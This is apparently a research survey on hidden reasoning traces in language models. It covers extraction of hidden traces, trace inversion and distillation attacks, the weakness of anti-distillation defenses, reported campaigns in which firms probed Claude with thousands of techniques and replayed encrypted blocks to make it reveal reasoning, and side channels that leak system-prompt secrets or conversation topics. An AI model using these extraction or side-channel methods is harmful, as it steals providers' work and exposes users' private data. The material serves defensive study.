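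The researchers also point to the style of the texts. In one, the model wrote as if it were searching Google for the exact question, then switched to Chinese while trying to recall a Chinese university textbook. In another, the summary contained only a statement that the model was ready to write its solution, while the extracted text contained the program itself. Such material rarely appears in a finished answer, and it does look like working notes. But a model that can write rough notes can also write new ones in the same style, so the style can't show that these were the original notes.

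This evidence makes it likely that some of the extracted texts were close copies, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how many. The 66.4% rate was measured on one open model, and there is no equivalent measurement for any commercial model.

### What the traces suggest about frontier models

Luo and colleagues wanted to know how the strongest models differ in their reasoning. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with one other OpenAI model and two from Anthropic on mathematics, general expert-level questions and programming. They finished their experiments before September 9, 2026, and reported them to both companies.

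They first checked whether the visible working affected the models' answers. On 80 competition mathematics problems, the three models that can run without reasoning scored between 25% and 72.5% that way. With visible working they scored between 81% and 91%, close to their normal results. Astra, which can't turn its reasoning off completely, scored 93.8% with visible working and 97.5% normally. The visible text evidently contributed much to the models' accuracy in mathematics. It mattered less on the expert-level questions, where one model scored 24% without reasoning, 27% with visible working and 33% normally.

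Astra's reasoning was the shortest, and a compression program shrank it the least, which suggests that it repeated itself less. The researchers also turned each mathematics trace into a tree, with a new branch wherever the model tried an alternative or went back to an earlier step. Astra's trees had a median of 27 nodes, compared with 60 to 136 for the other models. All four models' trees reached a similar depth. Astra seemed to take fewer detours on its way to a solution.

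Astra also skipped small steps. In a chemistry question about a molecule with 12 carbon, 18 hydrogen and 6 oxygen atoms, it wrote the valence-electron count as 48 + 18 + 36 = 102. Two of the other models first wrote that each carbon atom contributes 4 electrons, each hydrogen 1 and each oxygen 6. All four models still divided their working among activities such as analyzing, planning and checking in broadly similar proportions.

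The brevity of Astra's reasoning traces made them harder for weaker models to use. The researchers gave other models the traces without the final answers and asked them to finish the problems. Strong models did nearly as well as Astra, but three weaker ones did not. One of these got 18 problems wrong, even though the correct answer still appeared in the trace for 15 of them. Short traces may therefore be less useful for distillation into small models, although the researchers only had models read the traces and did not train any on them.

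It is unclear how much of this applies to the models' normal, hidden reasoning. On two open models, the visible working resembled ordinary traces in its vocabulary and mix of activities. For one model, it was almost as similar to an ordinary trace as two ordinary traces are to each other, and for the other it was somewhat less similar. But it was typically about 40% longer than the ordinary reasoning, whereas on three of the four commercial models it was shorter, even though the count included the final answer. The findings from the open models therefore don't fully carry over to the commercial ones, at least for length.

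The researchers also adapted their method to each of the OpenAI models, and the results depended on the wording. Astra's average visible output on the mathematics problems ranged from 594 to 1,755 tokens across different wordings, and in the shortest case it did most of its reasoning in the hidden trace. Some of the differences between models could therefore come from the wording. The method produced nothing on three newer models, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

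The claim that Astra reasons briefly has better support than the other findings because billed token counts, which don't depend on extraction, also show it. With normal reasoning on the same mathematics problems, Astra averaged 2,903 hidden tokens, and the other models ranged from 5,526 to 27,846. The findings about branches and skipped steps rely on the extracted text alone, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether that text reflects the commercial models' actual reasoning or is only a useful stand-in for it.

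Even an exact copy of the hidden trace could leave out part of the reasoning. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in writing. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out steps. Astra's small trees might mean that it considers fewer alternatives, or that it considers and rejects them without writing them down.

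## Rebuilding reasoning from answers and summaries

A company can train a rival model on any reasoning the model can learn from, even if the wording differs from the hidden trace. Another model may be able to write such reasoning from the answer and, if the provider releases one, a reasoning summary. Researchers tested this in 2026, while American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese companies of collecting millions of model outputs.

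### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

In one short problem, the task is to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). Here ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2) and a − 3b = (10, −4). Parallel vectors have proportional components, so (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4), which gives k = −1/3.

In distillation, the model that learns is called the student and the model that supplies the text is the teacher. The student predicts each token of the teacher's text from the tokens before it, and the training procedure corrects the student according to how badly it did:

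loss = −Σ log p(token | question and all earlier tokens)

If the student model trains only on the answer "−1/3", the training loss is a sum of only a few terms, and the student has to learn to reach the result without intermediate steps. A reasoning trace adds a term for every token of every step, and each step is fairly easy to predict from the one before. The student also practices methods, such as comparing ratios, that it can use on other problems.

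Reinforcement learning gives the student much less information per attempt than a written example does, because the student writes a whole solution and learns only whether the final answer was right. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues cite estimates of about one bit per attempt, compared with tens to thousands of bits from a written example.

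Real answers usually contain more than the final result. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini solved the vector problem, its visible answer included a few lines of algebra but left out the explanations, checks and revisions that a reasoning trace would contain.

### Trace inversion

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026, first posted in March) describes trace inversion, a method that generates a plausible reasoning trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a reasoning summary. The method trains a separate inversion model on data from a model with public traces, then applies it to a model that hides them.

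For the vector problem, the inversion model produced a long monologue that restated the condition in words, explained why the components must be proportional, and checked whether a negative multiple counts as parallel. GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning may have included none of these steps. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell, and that it makes no practical difference as long as a student model learns from the result.

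Because DeepSeek's R1 has public traces, they could compare inverted traces with the originals. Given summaries of R1's reasoning, an inversion model that had learned from a much weaker model wrote traces averaging 4,972 tokens, or 81% of the 6,131-token average for R1's own. Their ROUGE-L score against the originals was about 0.25, close to the 0.20 that Luo and colleagues found for two ordinary runs of one model. This rough comparison suggests that an inverted trace resembles the original about as much as a second run would, which is far from a copy.

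The main test used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as students. The researchers collected about 10,000 of the teacher's responses and trained the students on different versions of them. They used two inversion models, one that had learned from R1 and another from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The scores below are percentages on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions.

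| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Inverted traces (inversion model taught by R1) | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |
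| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Inverted traces (inversion model taught by the small model) | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| The small model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |

Inverted traces taught the students more than answers did. On MATH500, Qwen scored 76.0% after training on inverted traces and 68.4% after training on answers. But training on answers had made Qwen worse, so the gain from inverted traces over the original model was only 4.8 points. Llama scored 52.4% with inverted traces and 13.0% with answers, but its gain over the original model was only about 10 points. The drop to 19.8% with summaries looks more like a student picking up an unhelpful format than failing to learn mathematics, because summaries of R1's reasoning did far less damage.

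It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini. R1 is about as good at these subjects, and anyone can train on its traces directly. Training on them improved Qwen's JEEBench score as much as inversion did, and improved Llama's scores more on both tests. A competitor would therefore have had little reason to use GPT-5.4 mini.

Inversion would matter more if the teacher were much stronger than any model with public traces, and the experiments with the small model come closer to that situation. In these experiments, Qwen scored at least 10 points higher when trained on inverted traces than on the small model's own traces, so the teacher's answers evidently helped. Llama's results were mixed. The results are good evidence that reasoning ability can pass through answers and summaries, although the resulting Qwen student did no better than the small model itself, which scored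 81.4% on MATH500 and 32.6% on JEEBench.

The method also didn't help with programming. On a set of coding problems, Qwen stayed at 28.9% and Llama fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the inverted traces had a mathematical style that didn't suit code.

Qwen's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 67.0% with 5,000 of the teacher's responses to 80.8% with 15,000. Collecting 10,000 responses cost about $173 at list prices.

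Training on inverted traces sometimes worked better than training on genuine ones. When R1 was the teacher and the inversion model had also learned from R1, Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on inverted traces made without summaries, compared with 59.6% after training on R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues think this is because real traces contain dead ends, while an inversion model already has the answer and works directly toward it. Lu and colleagues also found that training on reconstructions could work as well as training on the originals. With the weaker inversion model, though, Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench, well below the 43.7% it reached with R1's real traces.

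### What further training does to the defenses

Researchers usually test a defense against distillation by training a student model on the protected output and measuring how well the student performs. Javaheri and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this test stops too early, because a serious competitor would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning.

They first compared the two kinds of training on eight small base models. Seven of them had higher average mathematics scores after reinforcement learning than after distillation, even though reinforcement learning provides little training signal. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best in all five cases where they had the resources to test it. It beat reinforcement learning alone by 0.5 to 1.3 points for three Qwen models and by 6 to 7 points for a Llama and a Gemma model.

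The reason may lie in what each method penalizes. Write T(x) for the probability that the teacher produces a solution x, and S(x) for the probability that the student does. Distillation in effect minimizes

Σ T(x) log [T(x) / S(x)]

If the teacher often uses a method that the student almost never would, S(x) is tiny and the penalty is large. The student therefore spreads its efforts over all the teacher's methods, including some it can't yet carry out properly. Reinforcement learning behaves more like minimizing

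Σ S(x) log [S(x) / T(x)]

where T now stands for an ideal teacher that gives only correct solutions. A method that the student never tries contributes nothing to this sum, so the student has no incentive to discover it. It gets more reliable at what it can already do.

A student model can benefit from stolen reasoning even if its score barely changes at first. Suppose distillation raises its chance of solving a certain problem from zero to 1%. In 128 independent attempts, it then has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once. Reinforcement learning can build on that success, which it couldn't do if the chance were still zero.

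*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes testing a defense by its effect on the student's "reasoning boundary", the set of problems a model can solve if it gets many attempts. Distillation extends this boundary more efficiently than reinforcement learning does, so a defender should measure it as well as the student's first-try accuracy. This qualifies the claim that reinforcement learning undoes a defense. Reinforcement learning can repair a student's accuracy, but if the defense kept the boundary from moving, the student would have far fewer solvable problems to learn from in later training.

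Javaheri and colleagues tested two defenses. The first, antidistillation sampling, selects the teacher's words partly to harm a student that trains on them, which the researchers call poisoning. Low poisoning cut the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, and medium poisoning cut it by 30%. The table gives the students' average scores on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

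| Traces the student trained on | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Medium poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The paper's claim that the defense breaks rests on the Qwen results. Poisoning hurt the student at first, but the difference vanished after reinforcement learning. However, a Qwen student that had seen no traces finished only 0.3 points behind the one with clean traces. On average, distillation had added almost no benefit for the defense to prevent, though the gain was one or two points on harder problems.

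Llama is the better test because clean traces added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. With poisoned traces, the student did worse than with no traces. The defense therefore worked in the only case where there was a gain to prevent. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that it can sometimes work, though they suspect the student did worse simply because its teacher was worse. Either way, the defense is better described as impractical than broken, because no provider is likely to give up a tenth of its model's accuracy.

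The second defense, which providers actually use, was to show a summary in place of the trace. The researchers had a weak model with no special training expand each summary and answer into a full solution. They started with an open teacher so they could compare the results with its real traces. A Llama student trained on the expanded summaries did worse at first than one trained on the real traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder problems.

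They also had the weak model write solutions without the summaries. Students trained on these solutions gained nothing after reinforcement learning, so the useful content must have come from the summaries. This answers a question the trace inversion study leaves open, which is whether the student learns from the teacher or from the model that does the rewriting.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on one commercial model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used the replay flaw to obtain the real traces of the first two. Again, students given expanded summaries performed about as well as students given the full traces. The researchers could not make this comparison for Google's model because Google had already fixed the flaw. They reported the results to all three companies, which agreed to publication.

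Summarizing was easy in this experiment because the median trace from Anthropic's model was only 175 tokens long, so a summary could keep most of what mattered. A model working on a hard problem may write tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody has shown that a few hundred words of summary preserve enough of what matters in a trace that long. The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics. In a second round of training with harder questions, a small gap did appear between the results from full traces and those from expanded summaries.

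Still, a summary or answer that explains a solution well enough to help a person will also help a student model, and a provider can't remove the steps from a proof without making it less useful to the person who asked for it. Garbling the reasoning trace doesn't help if a competitor works from the answer instead. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that strong distillation remains difficult to stop, and it argued for testing defenses against student models that adapt to them.

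### Reported campaigns

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, separates authorized from adversarial uses.

Some developers have found a model's answers useful even without its reasoning. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning was already hidden, and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

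In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets of distillation attacks. According to Lawfare, Google cited one involving 100,000 queries. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to those three companies. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, and moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, but some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished response. This is similar to trace inversion, except that Claude itself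 reconstructs the reasoning.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, were larger again:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main activity, according to Anthropic |
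|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write its reasoning in its answers and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and extracted the reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned reasoning traces, and had Claude grade other outputs |
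| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Ran its own users' conversations through Claude to make training data |

Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers thought they were using those companies' models, and some unknowingly sent passwords, internal documents and police records to Anthropic.

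In May, Anthropic told Matthew Green that it saw no security implications in replaying encrypted blocks. By September, it was saying that two competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had obtained some of the reasoning by replaying such blocks in new sessions.

These campaigns are some evidence that hidden traces are still valuable. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked. It probably would not have done this if it could have got equally good material from answers and summaries. Reconstruction may work less well for large models and long agentic tasks than for small models and school mathematics, or the company may not have tried it.

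But much of the traffic had nothing to do with traces. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu, Xiaomi and (in February) DeepSeek used it to judge answers. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent this. Refusing requests on a particular subject can help more. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which Zhipu thought were less well protected.

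Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and has not published the records behind them. In February it said it had identified the first three companies from network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used, and in some cases from what industry partners had seen.

The US government has since made similar accusations. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described campaigns going back to at least late 2024, which involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and billions of tokens. The agencies thought China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

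### How much distillation explains

The advisory called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

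American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

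In an April 2026 White House memorandum, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distilled copies of American models are similar and sell for less but do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned that distillation lets the copier remove safety protections.

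Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues give the skeptics some support, since the small models they trained improved mostly through reinforcement learning and only a little more from a teacher's traces. But those models trained on roughly 8,000 problems, while Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges with Alibaba alone. Neither number measures how much any Chinese model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the harvested material, which only the accused companies can do.

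## What token counts, response times and traffic patterns reveal

Even when a provider hides all of a model's reasoning, the billed token count, response time and encrypted traffic still give some indication of its length. Researchers have used such side channels to recover a secret that a model kept out of its answers and to guess the topics of other people's questions.

### How an amount can give away a secret

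Suppose an application's system prompt contains a secret that is either 0 or 1. The model reasons for about 300 tokens before answering if the secret is 0 and about 2,400 if it is 1, but the visible answer is the same. Anyone who learns the length of the reasoning then learns the secret without breaking the reasoning's encryption. Anything that grows with the length also reveals the secret, including the size of the encrypted reasoning block, the reasoning-token count, the price and the delay.

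Ordinary software also leaks information through timing. *DISARM* (2026), a study of these leaks in electronic devices, describes two common causes: code that takes a different path depending on a secret, and code that repeats a loop a secret number of times. Reasoning models are prone to both because the length of their reasoning depends on its content.

Information theory gives a way to measure the leak. If S is the secret and L is the observed length, the leak is

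I(S; L) = H(S) − H(S | L)

where H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the secret beforehand, in bits, and H(S | L) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A secret that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an uncertainty of one bit. If the two lengths never overlap, no uncertainty remains and the whole bit leaks. If the length has nothing to do with the secret, the leak is zero. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) defines leakage from network traffic in the same way. It proves that two activities with sufficiently different traffic must leak some information, unless disturbances along the route drown out the difference.

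In practice, a model's reasoning varies in length from run to run, so a single measurement can mislead. If the observer guesses wrong 10% of the time, each response reveals about 0.53 bits instead of 1. This variation slows the leak but doesn't stop it, because an observer who can ask the question nine times and take the majority guess will be wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts, as long as the errors are independent.

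Encryption does not prevent this leak, because it leaves the amount of text visible. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) shows formally that a proof of security against someone who sees only the encrypted text does not establish security against someone who also sees the timing.

In *Time Will Tell* (2024), Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie used a language model's response time to estimate how many tokens it had output. They then used the estimate to infer details such as the target language of a translation, since some languages typically need more tokens than others (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025).

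### Green's secret byte

Matthew Green tried this on hidden reasoning in May 2026, in the same project where he replayed encrypted blocks. He put a secret in an application's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and checked that the model obeyed. He then made the model reason much more when a chosen bit of the secret was 1 than when it was 0, while the visible answer stayed the same.

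*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports 80 trials, ten for each bit of an eight-bit secret. The amount of reasoning, which shows in both the token count and the size of the encrypted block, separated the ones from the zeros. Response time gave a very similar signal, so people using a chat application could also be attackers, because they can time its answers without seeing a block or a token count.

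The experiment is good evidence that the channel exists, but weaker evidence about real applications. Green chose the secret himself and deliberately made the difference in workload very large, calling the test "absurd". He presented the results as charts, without an error rate. The method is also slow, which puts short secrets at much greater risk than long instructions. At ten requests per bit and eight bits per character, a ten-character password would take 800 requests, and a 3,000-character system prompt would take 240,000.

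Green thinks no change to the encryption can fix this. Context binding would not help, because the attack doesn't involve replaying a block. It uses the length of the model's reasoning about the secret. The best remedy he can suggest is a policy check before the model starts thinking about something sensitive, but he points out that such a check often requires reasoning too.

### How much a token count can carry

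A provider can at least make the count less precise. Suppose the reported count can take any of 10,000 values. The most it can reveal in one response is

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits

and it reveals that much only if all the values are equally likely and the secret alone determines which one appears. If the provider rounds every count up to a multiple of 64, only 157 values remain:

log₂(157) ≈ 7.3 bits

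Rounding token counts to multiples of 64 removes six bits of information, because each reported value then stands for 64 possible counts and log₂(64) = 6. One provider was already doing this in September 2026.

These are upper limits, and how much rounding helps depends on the size of the difference being hidden. Counts of 300 and 310 both become 320, so rounding hides that difference completely. Counts of 300 and 2,400 become 320 and 2,432, so the secret in the first example is as exposed as before. Even a one-token difference can remain visible if it crosses a boundary, since 320 stays at 320 but 321 becomes 384.

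Coarser rounding hides more but makes the bill less accurate. Rounding up to the next power of two would leave only 15 possible values, or 3.9 bits, which is still more than the one bit needed to reveal a yes-or-no secret. It would also turn a count of 1,025 into 2,048, so a customer who paid by the rounded figure could pay almost twice as much. To close the channel completely, the provider would have to report the same number for every response, and the attacker could still measure response times.

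If a provider displays a rounded token count but charges for the exact one, the customer can work out the exact count from the price. Combining a day's charges into one total would obscure the counts for individual responses, but the attacker here is the customer, who can choose to send just one request that day.

### Why the count can't simply disappear

Providers charge for hidden reasoning by the token, so they have to give customers some account of their token use. Exact counts create side channels and also help attackers check whether an extracted trace is complete, but without them customers couldn't check their bills.

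Customers can check very little even with the token count. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether an outside auditor could detect a provider that overstated how much hidden reasoning its model had done. They describe a "trust paradox" in which every audit has to trust some evidence, and the available evidence comes from the provider, which has a financial reason to falsify it. In May 2026 they tested three published auditing methods by acting as a dishonest provider.

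| Auditing method | What the auditor checks | Average overstatement that went undetected |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether samples of a trace submitted by the provider fit the answer | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a length predicted from the question and answer | 247% |
| A statistical test | Whether the counts look right overall when the reasoning text is visible | 50.85% |

A 1,469% increase turns an honest reasoning bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. CoIn requires the provider to commit to a trace in advance with a cryptographic fingerprint, so the provider can't change it later. But the fingerprint can't show that the model wrote the trace while answering the question, and a trace that repeated its own passages still looked relevant to the answer. The PALACE figure depends on the provider supplying some of the training data for the auditor's prediction model. In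 the third case, the auditor can read all the reasoning, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and small understatements on some requests can hide large overstatements on others.

These laboratory results show what a dishonest provider could do without being caught, but they are not evidence that any provider does it. The largest percentage came from short traces, mostly two to seven blocks of 256 tokens, and Hoque and colleagues found that shorter traces generally allowed greater relative inflation.

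The remedies Hoque and colleagues discuss work partly by making the audit less predictable. When the auditor chose its scoring model only after the provider had committed to a trace, the share of invented blocks that passed fell from 73% to 28% or less. A more ambitious remedy is to count the tokens inside a protected area of the hardware that signs the result. This would settle disputes over how to count visible text, but with hidden reasoning the provider could still include padding that the model had never generated, so the signature would have to cover the computation as well as the count. They did not build such a system, and its cost at scale is unknown.

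When software agents send many requests through intermediaries, a request can be billed twice or charged to the wrong task. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches charges to signed receipts from the provider. The system adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and makes double charging easier to catch. But if the provider counts the tokens, a signed receipt can still contain an inflated count.

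Some evidence suggests that inflation is a practical concern. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) audited 15 real services from their responses alone and found behavior consistent with deliberate lengthening of the output in seven. This does not prove intent, since a response can be long for innocent reasons. The method also relies on the responses customers receive, so it provides little evidence about reasoning they never see.

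Auditing therefore conflicts with secrecy, because an auditor needs an exact token count for each request, preferably with proof, while a developer with a secret in the prompt is safer if the count is imprecise.

### Other users of the same machines

Prefix caching causes a different billing leak, which has been easier to fix. When two requests begin with the same text, a provider can reuse its work on the first for the second. The second answer then starts sooner, and the usage record may show that some tokens came from the cache at a lower price. A customer can therefore send a guess at someone else's prompt and learn from the speed or the bill whether the guess was right.

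*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers restricted sharing to requests from the same account after an audit found sharing between users on 7 of 17 commercial APIs. One account can still cover many people who don't trust each other, such as a reseller's customers. In the paper's tests, an attacker on the victim's own account picked the victim's prompt out of eight candidates 28% of the time, versus 12.5% by chance.

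Their system keeps one shared cache but hides its effects. It delays the first token until about when it would have arrived without caching, and it reports and bills cached tokens as if they were new. The attacker's advantage fell to within measurement noise. In its faster mode, the system kept about 98% of the throughput of unprotected sharing on two of the test workloads.

A provider can hide a cache hit just by withholding the discount and delaying the first token a little. Hiding the length of the reasoning in the same way would be much harder, because the provider would have to charge every customer for the longest trace and make them all wait as long as the slowest answer takes.

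Sun and Xiao also checked whether one request's workload noticeably slows other people's requests. They sent prompts of at least 98,000 tokens to the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and timed short requests sent just before and after. They found no difference beyond measurement noise. This is reassuring, but they tested only one model from each company and only some request patterns.

A program on the same server may be able to learn more. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how such a program can use delays in reading memory to tell how long a neighboring model spends generating text. The program can estimate the output's length from that duration and often tell whether the model refused, because refusals tend to be short. Detecting refusals this way fails on models that answer forbidden questions at full length.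 The attacker needs to run code on the same machine, which rules out most outsiders.

### What an eavesdropper can infer

An eavesdropper can learn from the size of encrypted data because ordinary web encryption leaves it almost unchanged:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Visible packet sizes are harmless when a server sends a large file in one go, but when a service sends an answer token by token, they follow the lengths of successive words. In 2024 researchers led by Roy Weiss used those lengths to reconstruct around 27% of AI assistants' responses. In the same year Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used differences in speed to identify the topic of a conversation on open-source systems with more than 90% precision, according to their abstract, which Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026).

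McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive subject. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different wordings and sending each one 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each response, they recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering questions, keeping 20 of the wordings for testing.

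The study scored classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% only if a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and 100%. According to the text, 17 models exceeded 98%, but the results table shows 12 above that level and 17 above 97%. Packet sizes revealed much more than timing for most models. OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces with the o1 series, but the classifier could still detect the topic of conversations with o1-mini, scoring 98.9%. All these results predate the fixes that several providers made in the second half of 2025.

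Nearly half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering. They would be rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they report that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms.

That projection is less certain than it sounds. The figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated questions, so "100% precision" would mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on those questions. The true false-alarm rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who searched 10,000 unrelated conversations for a single real one would get about ten false alarms, and would usually miss the real one. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The 100 wordings also ask nearly the same question, so the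 answers probably resemble each other more than real conversations about money laundering would. However, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and an eavesdropper could watch one person over many conversations.

### Patterns from guessing ahead

Speculative decoding, a technique for making models faster, causes some of the variation in packet size. A small model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. The server can then send several tokens at once when the guesses are right, but only one when they are wrong. Predictable passages produce larger packets, so the sequence of packet sizes depends on the text.

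In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 known questions a patient had asked a hypothetical medical chatbot. They trained a classifier on packet patterns recorded in advance for each question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the model's output was set to low randomness, the classifier was right 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding. With higher randomness, the range was 24% to 99.6%.

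The 77.6% figure came from a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Packet timing on that connection gave only 14.4% accuracy because network delays distorted it. Packet size is a more reliable signal for an eavesdropper than timing, since congestion slows packets without changing how much text they contain.

Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker did not know the exact questions. After Wei and colleagues had the questions reworded, the classifiers' highest accuracy in identifying the right one ranged from 18.8% to 40%. This is still far better than chance, and in a medical application, revealing even a rough idea of the disease would be a serious breach of privacy.

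Users of the chatbot could exploit the same technique. One of the designs took its guesses from a store of earlier conversations, so every correct guess revealed a phrase from the store. The researchers extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. They propose filling such stores only with public data and removing personal details.

### From topics to whole conversations

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct both sides of a conversation from its network traffic. The attacker must be able to observe the victim's connection and use the same application as an ordinary customer. The researchers first sent thousands of medical and legal questions and stored the text alongside the traffic it produced. They then looked up stored conversations with traffic patterns similar to a victim's. A language model wrote a response that fitted the observed lengths,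 and a second model inferred the likely question from it.

They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation. They counted an attack as successful if the result was at least 50% similar to the original, and about 95% of attacks met that threshold. They spent roughly $55 on API fees, plus time on their own hardware.

The result looks less dramatic when compared with the baselines, at least for the medical conversations. The medical questions followed a fixed structure, so the similar questions the system had looked up already scored 0.85 against the victim's on a measure of shared words. The finished reconstructions scored between 0.85 and 0.88. The method helped more with legal text, where each question contained a different contract clause. Scores rose from 0.47 to about 0.6 for questions and from 0.63 to as much as 0.94 for responses, although the response score did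 not rise for one of the six systems.

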